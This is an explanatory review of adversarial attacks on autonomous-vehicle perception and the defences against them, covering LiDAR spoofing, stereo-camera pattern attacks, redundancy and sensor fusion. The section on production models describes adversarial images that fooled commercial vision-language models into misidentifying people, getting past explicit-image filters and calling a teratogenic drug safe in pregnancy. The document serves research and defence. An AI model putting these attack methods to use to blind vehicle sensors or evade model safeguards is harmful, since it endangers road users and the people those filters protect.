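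Researchers had shown by 2017 that they could add false points in this way, but a handful of points is too few to register as an obstacle. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tried to make Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, report a vehicle about 5 metres ahead by spoofing walls and other shapes at various angles. None of these attempts worked, so the object detector was acting as an unintended defence. The researchers' equipment could cover only 8 degrees of the sensor's view, which is too narrow for a vehicle that close.

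That protection failed once the attacker took the detector into account. Cao and colleagues treated the positions of the false points as an adversarial perturbation and searched for the arrangement that Apollo was most likely to accept. An ordinary optimiser often got stuck on mediocre arrangements and succeeded only 30% of the time. Starting it from many different positions raised the success rate to about 75%. Sixty false points were enough, although a real car at that distance returns about 2,000.

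The attack needed full access to Apollo's model, and it did not transfer. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) took 20 patterns of points that fooled a later version of Apollo and tried them on two detectors of different design, but none worked on either. Keeping the model secret would have been a reasonable defence at this stage.

### CARLO and the rule about hidden objects

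Sun and colleagues argued that 60 points can pass for a car because detectors learn from real traffic, where cars are often partly hidden behind other cars. A partly hidden car returns few points, so the detector learns to accept a small number of points as a car. It doesn't learn that a car should return so few points only if something stands in front of it.

They used this to build an attack that required no knowledge of the model. It copied the sparse point pattern of a partly hidden car into the empty space 5 to 8 metres ahead. With more than 60 points, it succeeded over 80% of the time on all three detectors, which had different designs but had all failed to learn the same rule.

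Sun and colleagues retrained two detectors with spoofed patterns added to the training data. The attack's success rate fell only from 83.6% to 70.1% on one detector and from 88.3% to 79.7% on the other. Retraining also reduced average precision on the hardest real cars, which include heavily hidden ones, by more than 10%.

So they wrote the rule down as a separate check, called CARLO, that examines each reported vehicle after detection. If a laser beam returned from some point, everything on the straight line between the sensor and that point must be empty. CARLO uses this to calculate two ratios for each box:

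$$f=\frac{\text{empty cells in the box}}{\text{all cells in the box}},\qquad g=\frac{\text{points behind the box}}{\text{all points in the direction of the box}}$$

A real car's bodywork stops most beams, so both ratios are low. Suppose a fake car consists of 60 points, and another 940 beams in the same direction return from the road and buildings behind it. Then 940 of the 1,000 beams have passed through the space where the car appears to be, and *g* is 0.94. Computing *g*, the second ratio, takes about 5 milliseconds, while computing the first takes about 100. CARLO therefore uses *g* to settle clear cases and the first ratio for the rest, which takes an average of 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

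CARLO reduced the mean success rate of the attack to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the objects it rejected were fake, and the few real vehicles it rejected were all at least 40 metres away. Sun and colleagues also built a detector, SVF, that uses a view of the scene from the sensor's position, which gives it a better chance of learning the rule. SVF lowered the success rate to 2.3%.

CARLO was also tested against an adaptive attack, which searched for points that would make the detector draw a smaller box, since a smaller box contains less empty space. The attack failed because moving the points barely changed the size of the box. But the test covered only one way of getting around CARLO, and used only fake cars in the open at close range.

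### The frustum attack

CARLO assumed that a fake car would have nothing in front of it. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues violated that assumption in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) by placing the false points in line with a real car, usually behind it. A box around the car in a camera image corresponds to a frustum, a pyramid-shaped region of space that widens with distance, and any points inside it line up with the car.

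In one example, the real car was 25 metres away and returned 238 points. The attack put 20 false points 7 metres behind it, and the perception system reported a car there. If no beam gets past the real car, there are no points behind the fake one and *g* is zero. A car hidden behind another is also supposed to return few points, so the attack obeys the rule that CARLO checks.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million of these attacks on recorded driving data against seven perception systems, some of which also used a camera. For nearly every real car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one combination of position and number of points succeeded. That is a worst-case figure, and an attacker who had to guess the right combination would often fail. On average, though, fewer than 20 points were enough for nearly all of the systems, and the points could be scattered at random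 within the frustum.

They then took successful attacks and ran them again with a defence in place:

| Defence | Share of successful attacks that still worked |
|---|---|
| CARLO | 92% to 100%, depending on the perception system |
| SVF | 90% |
| Shadow-Catcher | 58% to 91% |

Shadow-Catcher examines the empty region that an object should cast behind it, like a shadow. It caught the attack better than CARLO did, but it also rejected at least 64% of real vehicles in these tests, which would make it useless on a road. Hallyburton and colleagues argue that a fourth defence, LIFE, would also fail because it compares the camera's view with a flattened LiDAR view, and the false points line up in both. They did not test this, but LIFE's designers had listed false points behind real objects as a common cause of failure.

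CARLO also struggled against simpler attacks at longer range. Sun and colleagues had tested fake cars only up to 8 metres away. At 30 metres, a car takes up much less of the sensor's view, so fewer beams pass through a fake one and show that it isn't real. Ordinary spoofing succeeded at that distance almost as often with CARLO as without it.

An attacker could even use CARLO to hide a real car. False points placed behind the car make beams appear to pass through it, so CARLO rejects it as a fake. With up to 200 false points, this worked on as many as 40% of cars 50 metres away. The attack exploits a check that CARLO itself introduced. It is dangerous because the system deletes an object that fails the check, when it could instead slow down or wait for more evidence.

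The evidence for the frustum attack is also limited, because the spoofing device and the LiDAR under attack both stayed still in the physical experiments. Only the target car between them sometimes moved. Aiming a laser at the sensor of a moving car is harder, and Hallyburton and colleagues say nobody had fully demonstrated it.

### Random timing and coded pulses

All of this work used or imitated one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. Sun and colleagues had measured a maximum of 200 false points across 10 degrees and took that as the attacker's limit. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) used better equipment to test nine LiDARs. On the VLP-16, they far exceeded this limit and could add more than 6,000 points across 80 degrees, in shapes they chose beforehand.

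That is enough to fake a complete nearby car, so the attacker no longer has to rely on the detector accepting a sparse one. Sato and colleagues warn that defences that expect fake objects to look different from real ones, such as that of Sun and colleagues, may therefore stop working. CARLO had assumed an empty foreground and a weak spoofer, and both assumptions were unsafe by 2023.

The newer sensors were much harder to control, mainly because of features meant to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another. To place a point, an attacker has to know when the sensor will fire. Many newer LiDARs vary that moment at random. If the attacker's guess is off by a time Δ*t*, the false point lands in the wrong place by

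$$\Delta d=\frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

A timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves a false point by 1.5 metres, about the typical error on the tested sensor with the least random timing. On another sensor, the typical error was 33 metres. Randomising the timing doesn't require the LiDAR to detect the attack or have any information about the object detector that processes its data. Sato and colleagues measured false points on seven LiDARs and could draw a chosen shape only on the VLP-16.

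They then used these measurements to simulate fake cars in front of five object detectors. Random timing cut the average success rate from at least 80% to between 16% and 34%. But the benefit depended heavily on the data used to train the detector, as shown by five versions of one design, PointPillars:

| Training data | Success without random timing | Average with random timing |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |
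| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |

The last two versions would report a car from as few as 10 points, so even badly scattered fake points were enough. The test also counted an attack as successful if any detected object overlapped the intended position at all, which favoured the attacker. Still, a sensor feature that protects one detector may not protect another of the same design.

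One LiDAR, the Hesai XT32, used fingerprinting instead. It appears to send its pulses in pairs with a particular gap and to ignore echoes without that gap. Random pulses sometimes matched the gap, and up to 113 false points got through. In simulation, limiting the attack to 100 points reduced the success of fake cars by only 3% on average, because the detectors needed so few points. A limit of 10 would have helped much more. A more complicated pulse code could achieve that, but Sato and colleagues note that it would be difficult to design one that kept the laser safe for people's eyes.

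Both features rely on the attacker having to match the sensor's timing or code. This is necessary to make a fake car appear in a chosen place, but not to hide a real one. Sato and colleagues sent pulses so frequently that nearly every measurement in the affected area picked up a false echo. This scattered the real car's points to random distances, so they no longer formed the shape of a car. In an outdoor test, the attack hid five real vehicles from Apollo's detector for more than 10 seconds.

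The attack worked on most of the newer sensors with random timing. In simulation, random timing reduced the attack's success by 35% on average compared with the VLP-16, and fingerprinting reduced it by 63%. An attacker has to displace most of a car's points to hide it, and only about 100 could be displaced on the XT32. One of the sensors with random timing, the Ouster OS1-32, was almost immune, but only because suitable laser parts for its unusual wavelength were not available, and it would lose that protection if they went on sale.

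Later work reports similar results. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers for *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* and concluded that creating a fake object within 5 metres of a car with modern sensors remains difficult. Cao and colleagues introduced that attack in 2019, so sensor makers seem to have made progress against it. However, attackers can still hide objects. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) reports that existing countermeasures do not prevent serious failures such as missing a pedestrian. Once the points have scattered, the point cloud contains too little information to recover the scene, so the paper proposes rebuilding the scene from the full light signal that the sensor receives.

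Attackers can also target a vehicle's estimate of its own position, which many robots get by matching each LiDAR scan to earlier ones. Streets and rooms with many distinctive shapes used to offer some protection, since a few false points could not outweigh so many real ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcame this protection by changing the false points over time to mislead the matching process. The paper also presents a defence that compares the result with data from the vehicle's inertial sensors, which measure its motion without any outside signal. The defence detected the paper's own attack and corrected much of the position error. It assumes that the attacker has not tampered with the inertial sensors, which is reasonable if the attacker has only a laser.

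### Stripes and stereo cameras

A stereo camera estimates distance without sending out a signal that someone could imitate. It takes two pictures from slightly different positions and measures how far each detail shifts between them. If the lenses are a distance *B* apart, the focal length is *F* pixels and the shift is *s* pixels, the distance is

$$Z=\frac{F\,B}{s}$$

The method works only if the software can match each detail in the left picture to the same detail in the right. Repeating patterns make this difficult because every stripe looks like the next. Suppose *F* is 700 pixels, *B* is 12 centimetres and an object is 10 metres away, which gives a shift of 8.4 pixels. If the stripes are 4 pixels apart and the software matches each one to the stripe next to the correct one, the shift becomes 12.4 or 4.4 pixels. The object then appears to be 6.8 or 19.1 metres away.

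In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used this ambiguity to build an attack that controls the error precisely. They made obstacles appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer on the ZED2, a popular commercial camera. The same weakness affected two standard matching algorithms, three deep-learning models, a second commercial camera and a system that combines stereo images with LiDAR.

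The attack uses a simple pattern and no machine learning. Adversarial training on small pixel changes would probably do little against it, because the error comes from how the system measures depth. Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that the best existing defences were ineffective. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) explains that the same error can happen without an attacker, for example with the regular bars of a fence.

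Their own defence uses the similarity scores that the software calculates when it compares the two pictures. In the traditional algorithms, it detects repeating patterns and stops the software from choosing the wrong match. They also modified the deep-learning models to respond differently to such patterns. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says the aim was to fix the root cause instead of adding more examples to the training data. This should cover untried repeating patterns, and it would make the camera safer around fences even without an attack. However, CARLO also started from a sound physical principle, and its other assumptions came to light only when other people designed an attack against it.

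## Do different models make different mistakes?

A car maker can use two detectors instead of defending one. If the car accepts an object when either one reports it, an attacker has to fool both at once.

On paper the gain is large. Suppose each detector misses 1% of objects. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same object only 0.01% of the time. But suppose a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, such as low sun or an odd vehicle that was missing from the training data. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If *p* is each detector's miss rate and β is the fraction of misses with a shared cause, then roughly

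$$P(\text{both miss})=\beta p+\big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

With *p* at 1% and β at 0.1, the joint miss rate is 0.108%, almost eleven times the figure for independent detectors. Adding a third detector would hardly help if the shared cause affects all three, because the rate would stay at about 0.1%. With independent misses, it would fall to one in a million.

These rates describe accidental joint failures in ordinary traffic, and a low rate doesn't limit the risk from an attack. If both detectors share a blind spot that comes up in one scene in 1,000, an attacker who can reproduce it with a sticker may make them both miss the same sign every time.

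### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers relied on independence long before cars used neural networks. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The classic test of the idea is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

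Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that applied geometric rules to radar points to decide whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on another million cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

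Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. If program *i* fails at a rate of *p*ᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same test is

$$P_{\text{more}}=1-\prod_i(1-p_i)-\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\ne i}(1-p_j)$$

which is what remains after subtracting the chance that none fails and the chance that exactly one does. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this predicts about 127 joint failures in a million tests. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. In two of those tests, eight programs failed together.

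About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer once the computer rounds the numbers. The shared faults all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistakes.

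They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. A recent replication supports both points. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. The agents used 23 models and wrote in three programming languages, but the programs still had 429 joint failures, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle is enough when the points form a long, flat triangle.

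Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. One program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and much of the gain came from the other members of its group nearly always outvoting it. But voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

Testing can reveal that systems' failures are dependent, but it can't realistically confirm that they are independent when the systems are very reliable. Butler and Finelli of NASA make this argument about separately written software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 cases and their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10 billion cases, and checking that rate would take tens of billions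 of tests.

### Why one perturbation works on several models

Two neural networks trained on the same images are in much the same position as two programmers with the same specification. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that this explains transfer. A feature, in their account, is any number *f*(*x*) that a model can calculate from an image. With two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted perturbation:

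$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Some features of a cat, such as the shape of its ears, might help a network recognise it and also survive small changes to the image. Other features, such as a faint texture that people don't notice, predict the label well but reverse under a tiny change. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a network uses both kinds. Another network trained on similar images will probably learn many of the same fragile features, and a perturbation that reverses them will fool both.

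To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network assigned it a randomly chosen label, then recorded that label as correct. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as ships or frogs. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about the labels.

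In a harder version of the experiment, all images of a given class, such as dogs, got the same wrong label. A network that had learned the visible shapes would have given dogs that label and been wrong on nearly all ordinary images, but the new network classified 43.7% of them correctly. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on images of this kind. Perturbations from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

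Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that this can't explain every perturbation. He took a target network *f* and ten other networks *f*ᵢ of the same design, and searched for a perturbed image *x*′ that minimised

$$L\big(f(x'),\,y_{\text{wrong}}\big)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L\big(f_i(x'),\,y\big)$$

Nakkiran's attack pushes a target network towards a wrong label while keeping ten other networks on the correct one. It fooled the target 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the perturbations transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary projected gradient descent. A network trained on images perturbed with his method learned almost nothing useful about ordinary images. Some perturbations evidently exploit quirks of a single network, which he calls bugs.

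Ilyas and colleagues replied that they never claimed fragile features were the only cause, and that his result strengthens the link between those features and transfer. In another response, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that faint traces of robust features could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one version of the relabelling experiment. This weakens the evidence somewhat but leaves most of the effect unexplained.

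The kind of perturbation an ordinary attack produces matters for redundancy. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked a CIFAR-10 network and measured the effect on four other networks with the same design but different random starting points. The table gives the share of successful perturbations that barely changed the combined output of those four networks.

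| L∞ limit | Ordinary networks | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | | 3.5% |

A sister network would therefore be a useful backup against the smallest perturbations, but for ordinary networks that benefit is gone at the usual limit of 8/255. The benefit persists at larger perturbations when the networks are adversarially trained.

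Perturbations that exploit one network's quirks also seem easy to disrupt. Crawford and colleagues made some with Nakkiran's method, then applied small random rotations, crops and colour changes. The network returned to the correct label in 86% of cases, while 95% of ordinary perturbations still worked. A moving camera changes the view in similar ways, so the attacks that still work on a road may be mostly those that transfer between networks.

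### Ensembles of weak defences

Combining several defences is another form of redundancy. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three such combinations with attacks designed for them. One was feature squeezing, which classifies the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and raises an alarm if the results differ too much. The two methods seem to complement each other, since reducing the colours removes small perturbations to many pixels and smoothing removes large perturbations to a few. The designers of feature squeezing had reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attackers who didn't know about the defence.

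He et al. searched for perturbations that survived each step of a defence combining colour reduction with smoothing. On MNIST, the average L2 size of a successful perturbation was 1.38 with no defence, 1.29 with smoothing, and 3.86 with colour reduction, which made each pixel black or white. Smoothing gave no protection, and the combination was not much stronger than colour reduction alone.

Another defence combined three detectors that different researchers had designed separately. The perturbations needed to evade all three were only slightly larger than those needed to evade the strongest one alone. He and colleagues also found that perturbations made to defeat one defence often defeated others, which may be why adding more defences helped so little.

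*ATHENA* (2020) argues for using many more than three models. Its defence trains a separate classifier for each of many image transformations and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. The reasoning is that each transformation stops some attacks, so a large and varied collection should stop the attacks that any one of them misses. But *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) ran adaptive attacks on ensembles of this general type and concluded that they do not provide the expected robustness.

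A more recent design, "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" (2024), puts the ensemble inside one network. It feeds the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and attaches a separate classifier to each of several internal layers. It then adjusts the classifiers' scores so that no layer or label dominates, and takes the third-highest score for each label, so an attacker who fools one layer should gain nothing. The paper reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. Attacks on the network also produced recognisable pictures of the target object, which suggested that the gradient was sound.

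Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the gradient was hidden after all. They trained the defence with the designers' code and measured 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Projected gradient descent with 500 steps lowered this to 54.0%. Perturbations computed on a copy that simply averaged the layers' scores lowered the real defence's accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over the random noise and tuning the attack lowered it to about 11%, and to 14% on CIFAR-100. The layers all process the same image, and one small perturbation apparently misled several of them.

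These figures come from 100 test images per collection and don't cover the designers' larger models or the versions with adversarial training, which weren't public. An earlier version of the evaluation reported incorrect results because a bug allowed perturbations ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the error, so attack results need independent checking too.

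### Attacks on production models

Attackers can sometimes fool several commercial models without access to any of them. In May 2026, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested models that answer questions about pictures. They used public versions of CLIP, a type of model that represents images and text as comparable lists of numbers. For a source image *x* and a target image *x*ₜ, they searched for the perturbation that made the two look most alike to a group of CLIP models *f*ᵢ:

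$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i \mathrm{sim}\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x_t)\big)$$

The search used ordinary projected gradient descent, usually with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The perturbations succeeded in 22% to 100% of attempts across six production models, in tests on identifying famous people and getting past filters for explicit images.

The range is wide partly because the tests had different goals. With 90 altered photographs of public figures, four models named the person the attacker had chosen in 22% to 54% of cases, and failed to name the real person in 84% to 96%. The higher figures are the closer comparison for an attack on a car, because someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign usually doesn't care what it detects instead.

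In one example, the researchers altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to resemble a prenatal supplement. They then asked six models from different companies whether the pictured product was safe to take during pregnancy. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug. The other five answered yes every time, so a majority vote would have given the dangerous answer.

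Some models were more vulnerable than others. When the researchers altered eight photographs of historical events to make them seem fake, they fooled Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview every time and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5% of attempts. In screenshots of news articles, altering only the photograph failed against every model because the models could still read the text. The attack worked when the perturbation covered the whole screenshot. Attacks on pictures of drug packages needed a perturbation limit of 32/255.

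This is strong evidence that models from different companies can share weaknesses, but less direct evidence about driving. The attackers supplied digital files, so their perturbations did not have to survive printing, distance or changing light. They could also test their images privately and keep the ones that worked, which is harder to do with a sticker on a public road.

### Models that differ more

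Adversarial training can make models fail on the same perturbations more often. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (*Defense That Attacks*, 2025) adversarially trained 36 network designs and compared them with versions trained normally. They computed perturbations on eight of the networks, with an L∞ limit of 16/255, and tested them on 16 others. The table gives the average accuracy of the networks under attack, so a lower figure means the perturbations transferred better.

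| Perturbations computed on | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained networks | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary networks | 48.1% | 32.9% |

An adversarially trained backup resists perturbations generated using ordinary networks fairly well, but is very weak against those generated using another adversarially trained network. Awad and colleagues think this is because adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar robust features. They published all their models, so an attacker wouldn't need to train their own.

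The figures probably overstate the effect at smaller perturbation limits, because the perturbations were twice the usual size and the accuracies include images that the target would have misclassified anyway. Crawford and colleagues' results are also mixed, since a quarter of the perturbations of this size that fooled an adversarially trained network barely affected its sister networks.

Using a different architecture can help. In Awad and colleagues' tests, perturbations made with projected gradient descent transferred poorly between convolutional networks, which process images with small local filters, and vision transformers, which compare patches across the whole image. But a newer attack that focuses on the pixels contributing most to the prediction transferred much better. The protection therefore depended partly on the attack method and may shrink as attacks improve.

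The LiDAR attacks on Apollo showed a similar limit. Using a different detector design stopped attacks that used patterns computed for Apollo's own detector, but not attacks that copied the points of a partly hidden car. The copied points still worked because the detectors had all learned from similar traffic that a few points can indicate a car.

An attacker who has both models doesn't need transfer at all. The attacker can add their losses together and search for one perturbation that fools both:

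$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \Big[L\big(f_1(x+\delta),y\big)+L\big(f_2(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

An attacker who buys the car has both detectors, but the second still makes it harder to find a perturbation that works, because fewer perturbations fool both. How much harder depends on the pair, and can't be measured by attacking each detector separately. Both detectors process the same camera image, so the attacker has only one input to change. A second detector that used a different kind of sensor would add another input.

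## Does adding sensors stop an attacker?

The protection added by a different kind of sensor depends on how many sensors the attacker can corrupt at once and on what the car does when sensor readings conflict.

### Counting the corrupted sensors

Suppose *n* sensors all measure the same quantity, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. An attacker can make up to *q* of them report any value, and the rest report the correct distance. Two limits follow:

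$$n\ge q+1:\ \text{the car can notice a conflict}\qquad\quad n\ge 2q+1:\ \text{the car can recover the true value}$$

If an attacker can corrupt at most *q* sensors, then with *q* + 1 sensors at least one is clean, and any false reading conflicts with its reading. With 2*q* + 1, the clean sensors outnumber the corrupted ones, so a majority vote gives the correct reading.

Suppose at most one sensor is corrupted (*q* = 1). If two sensors report 20 and 60 metres, the car can detect that one is wrong but can't tell which. It could assume the shorter distance and brake, but then an attacker could make it brake unnecessarily by faking a short reading. If a third sensor also reports 20 metres, the true distance must be 20, because at most one of the three is corrupted. The result also depends on how the car combines the readings. The median is 20, while the average is 33, and the attacker can push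 the average as high as they like by making the false reading larger.

In control systems, sensors often measure different things, and a mathematical model links their readings over time. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved a matching limit for this case. The system's state *x* follows a known rule, and the attacker adds an error *e* of any size to the readings *y* of up to *q* sensors:

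$$x^{(t+1)}=Ax^{(t)},\qquad y^{(t)}=Cx^{(t)}+e^{(t)}$$

The true state can be recovered from *T* rounds of readings exactly when

$$\big|\,\mathrm{supp}(Cz)\cup\mathrm{supp}(CAz)\cup\dots\cup\mathrm{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\,\big|>2q\quad\text{for every } z\neq 0$$

*z* is the difference between two possible states, and the left-hand side counts the sensors whose readings would differ between them. Any two states must therefore give different readings on more than 2*q* sensors. If the readings differed on only 2*q* sensors, an attacker could corrupt *q* of them to match the wrong state. The readings would then be the same as if the wrong state were true and the attacker had corrupted the other *q*.

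A system can therefore correct an attack only if fewer than half of its sensors are corrupted. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all systems reach this limit, so three sensors can usually tolerate one being corrupted, and five can tolerate two. But "almost all" refers to systems with arbitrary values in *A* and *C*, and real designs can be exceptions. Suppose a car has five sensors, one for its position and four for its speed. Two states that differ only in position produce different readings on only one sensor, so the car cannot correct an attack on that sensor, however many readings it takes.

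The proof assumes exact readings, a known linear system and an attacker who keeps to the same set of sensors. Object detection on a road doesn't meet the first two assumptions, so the result is best taken as an upper limit on what redundancy could achieve in ideal conditions.

### Sensors that measure different things

A car's sensors are a lot like those in the position and speed example. Only the cameras can read a sign, but LiDAR and radar can also detect whether something solid is ahead. The three differ in quality. According to Khan and colleagues, cameras do poorly in low light, while radar works well in fog and rain but locates objects less precisely than the other two.

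One sensor can allow much more accurate detection than another. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) lists published scores for several detectors with different sensors. The scores are mean average precision, which is averaged over object types and runs from 0 to 1 here. One detector scored 0.333 with cameras, 0.576 with LiDAR and 0.664 with both. Weighting the camera and LiDAR equally would waste much of the LiDAR's accuracy, which is one reason designers let a network learn how to combine them.

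Several identical cameras would be equivalent sensors, but a single sticker can mislead them all, so *q* equals *n*. In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) similarly argue that extra sensors help against random attacks but not against an attacker who knows that type of sensor. They recommend a mixture of sensors and algorithms, with backup modules that take over when the main module fails.

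### What fusion does with a conflict

In late fusion, the LiDAR detector may report an object that the camera detector doesn't, so the system needs a rule for deciding whether to accept it. The rule determines how many sensors an attacker has to fool:

| The car accepts an object if | To hide a real object | To create a fake one |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors reports it | Both | One |
| Both sensors report it | One | Both |
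| At least two of three report it | Two | Two |

With only two sensors, no simple voting rule protects against both kinds of error when one sensor is corrupted. This is the same limit as in the counting argument, where recovering the truth takes at least three sensors if one is corrupted. The table holds only if each sensor can detect the object when nobody interferes, which isn't always true at night or at long range.

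Engineers write such rules by hand for many driving systems. This lets them swap one detector for another, find the cause of an error more easily and add fixed safety rules, according to *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021).

Some early-fusion designs merge the sensors at the data level, for example by attaching information from the image to each LiDAR point. Most of the newest ones work at the feature level. Separate networks process the image and the point cloud, and the system combines the features they produce. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this with a single layer that takes image features *a* and LiDAR features *b*:

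$$c_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j+\sum_k v_{ik}\,b_k$$

If a perturbation changes the first image feature by Δ, every fused feature *cᵢ* changes by *w*ᵢ₁Δ, even though the LiDAR data are clean. With a weight of 0.2 and a change of 10, the fused feature moves by 2. Like averaging the distances, this sum doesn't check whether the sensors agree. Later layers could learn to check, but ordinary traffic gives them few training examples in which the camera and LiDAR conflict because someone has tampered with one of them.

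### A traffic cone that both sensors miss

The counting limits guarantee nothing if the attacker can corrupt every sensor, and Cao and colleagues showed that a single object can do this to a camera and a LiDAR. A sticker changes an object's colours but barely affects its LiDAR points. Its shape affects both. Their attack, MSF-ADV, starts with a digital model of an ordinary object *S*, such as a traffic cone, and looks for a slightly different shape *S*′ that neither detector recognises:

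$$\min_{S'}\ \mathbb{E}_t\Big[s_{\text{camera}}\big(t(S')\big)+s_{\text{LiDAR}}\big(t(S')\big)\Big]+\lambda R(S')\quad\text{with}\quad \|S'-S\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The two *s* terms are the detectors' confidence that an object is there, and *t* turns and shifts the object so that the attack works from different positions. *R* keeps the surface smooth enough to print. Each corner point could move by at most ε along each axis, usually 2 centimetres. Because the objective lowers both scores, the attacker doesn't need to know which rule the car uses to combine them.

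One obstacle was the step that sorts LiDAR points into cells. Like rounding in the toy classifier, this step has no useful gradient, because a point is either inside a cell or outside it. Cao and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation. A genetic algorithm, which doesn't use gradients, succeeded only 9% of the time even with twice as many attempts.

They tested the attack on detectors from Apollo and another open-source driving system, Autoware, which both combine their sensors using hand-written rules. For each type of object, they used 100 scenes from KITTI, a dataset of recorded driving, and placed the object 7 metres ahead, roughly the braking distance at 25 miles an hour. The detectors had found the normal version of the object in every scene. An attack counted as successful only if both the camera and the LiDAR detector missed the altered version.

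The attack succeeded in all 100 scenes with the cone and with a bench, and in 91 to 97 with a toy car, depending on the pair of detectors. Random dents of about the same size as the changes to the cone worked only 8% of the time, so the detectors would seldom miss an ordinary damaged cone. The 105 people surveyed generally thought the altered cone looked as innocent as a normal one. When the changes were limited to half a centimetre, the attack still succeeded 76% of the time.

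An object made for one pair of detectors also worked on another pair about 75% of the time. That figure probably overstates transfer to an unfamiliar car, because Cao and colleagues built all four pairs from two camera detectors and two LiDAR detectors, so the second pair usually shared a detector with the first.

They also printed some of the objects and ran a simulated car. The table compares normal and altered versions.

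| Test | Normal object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size cube, LiDAR on a real car | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Miniature cone, camera and LiDAR | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed at 18 of 20 positions |
| Same cone, a different LiDAR detector | Detected at 16 of 20 positions | Missed at 17 of 20 positions |
| Simulated Apollo car at 30 km/h | No collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

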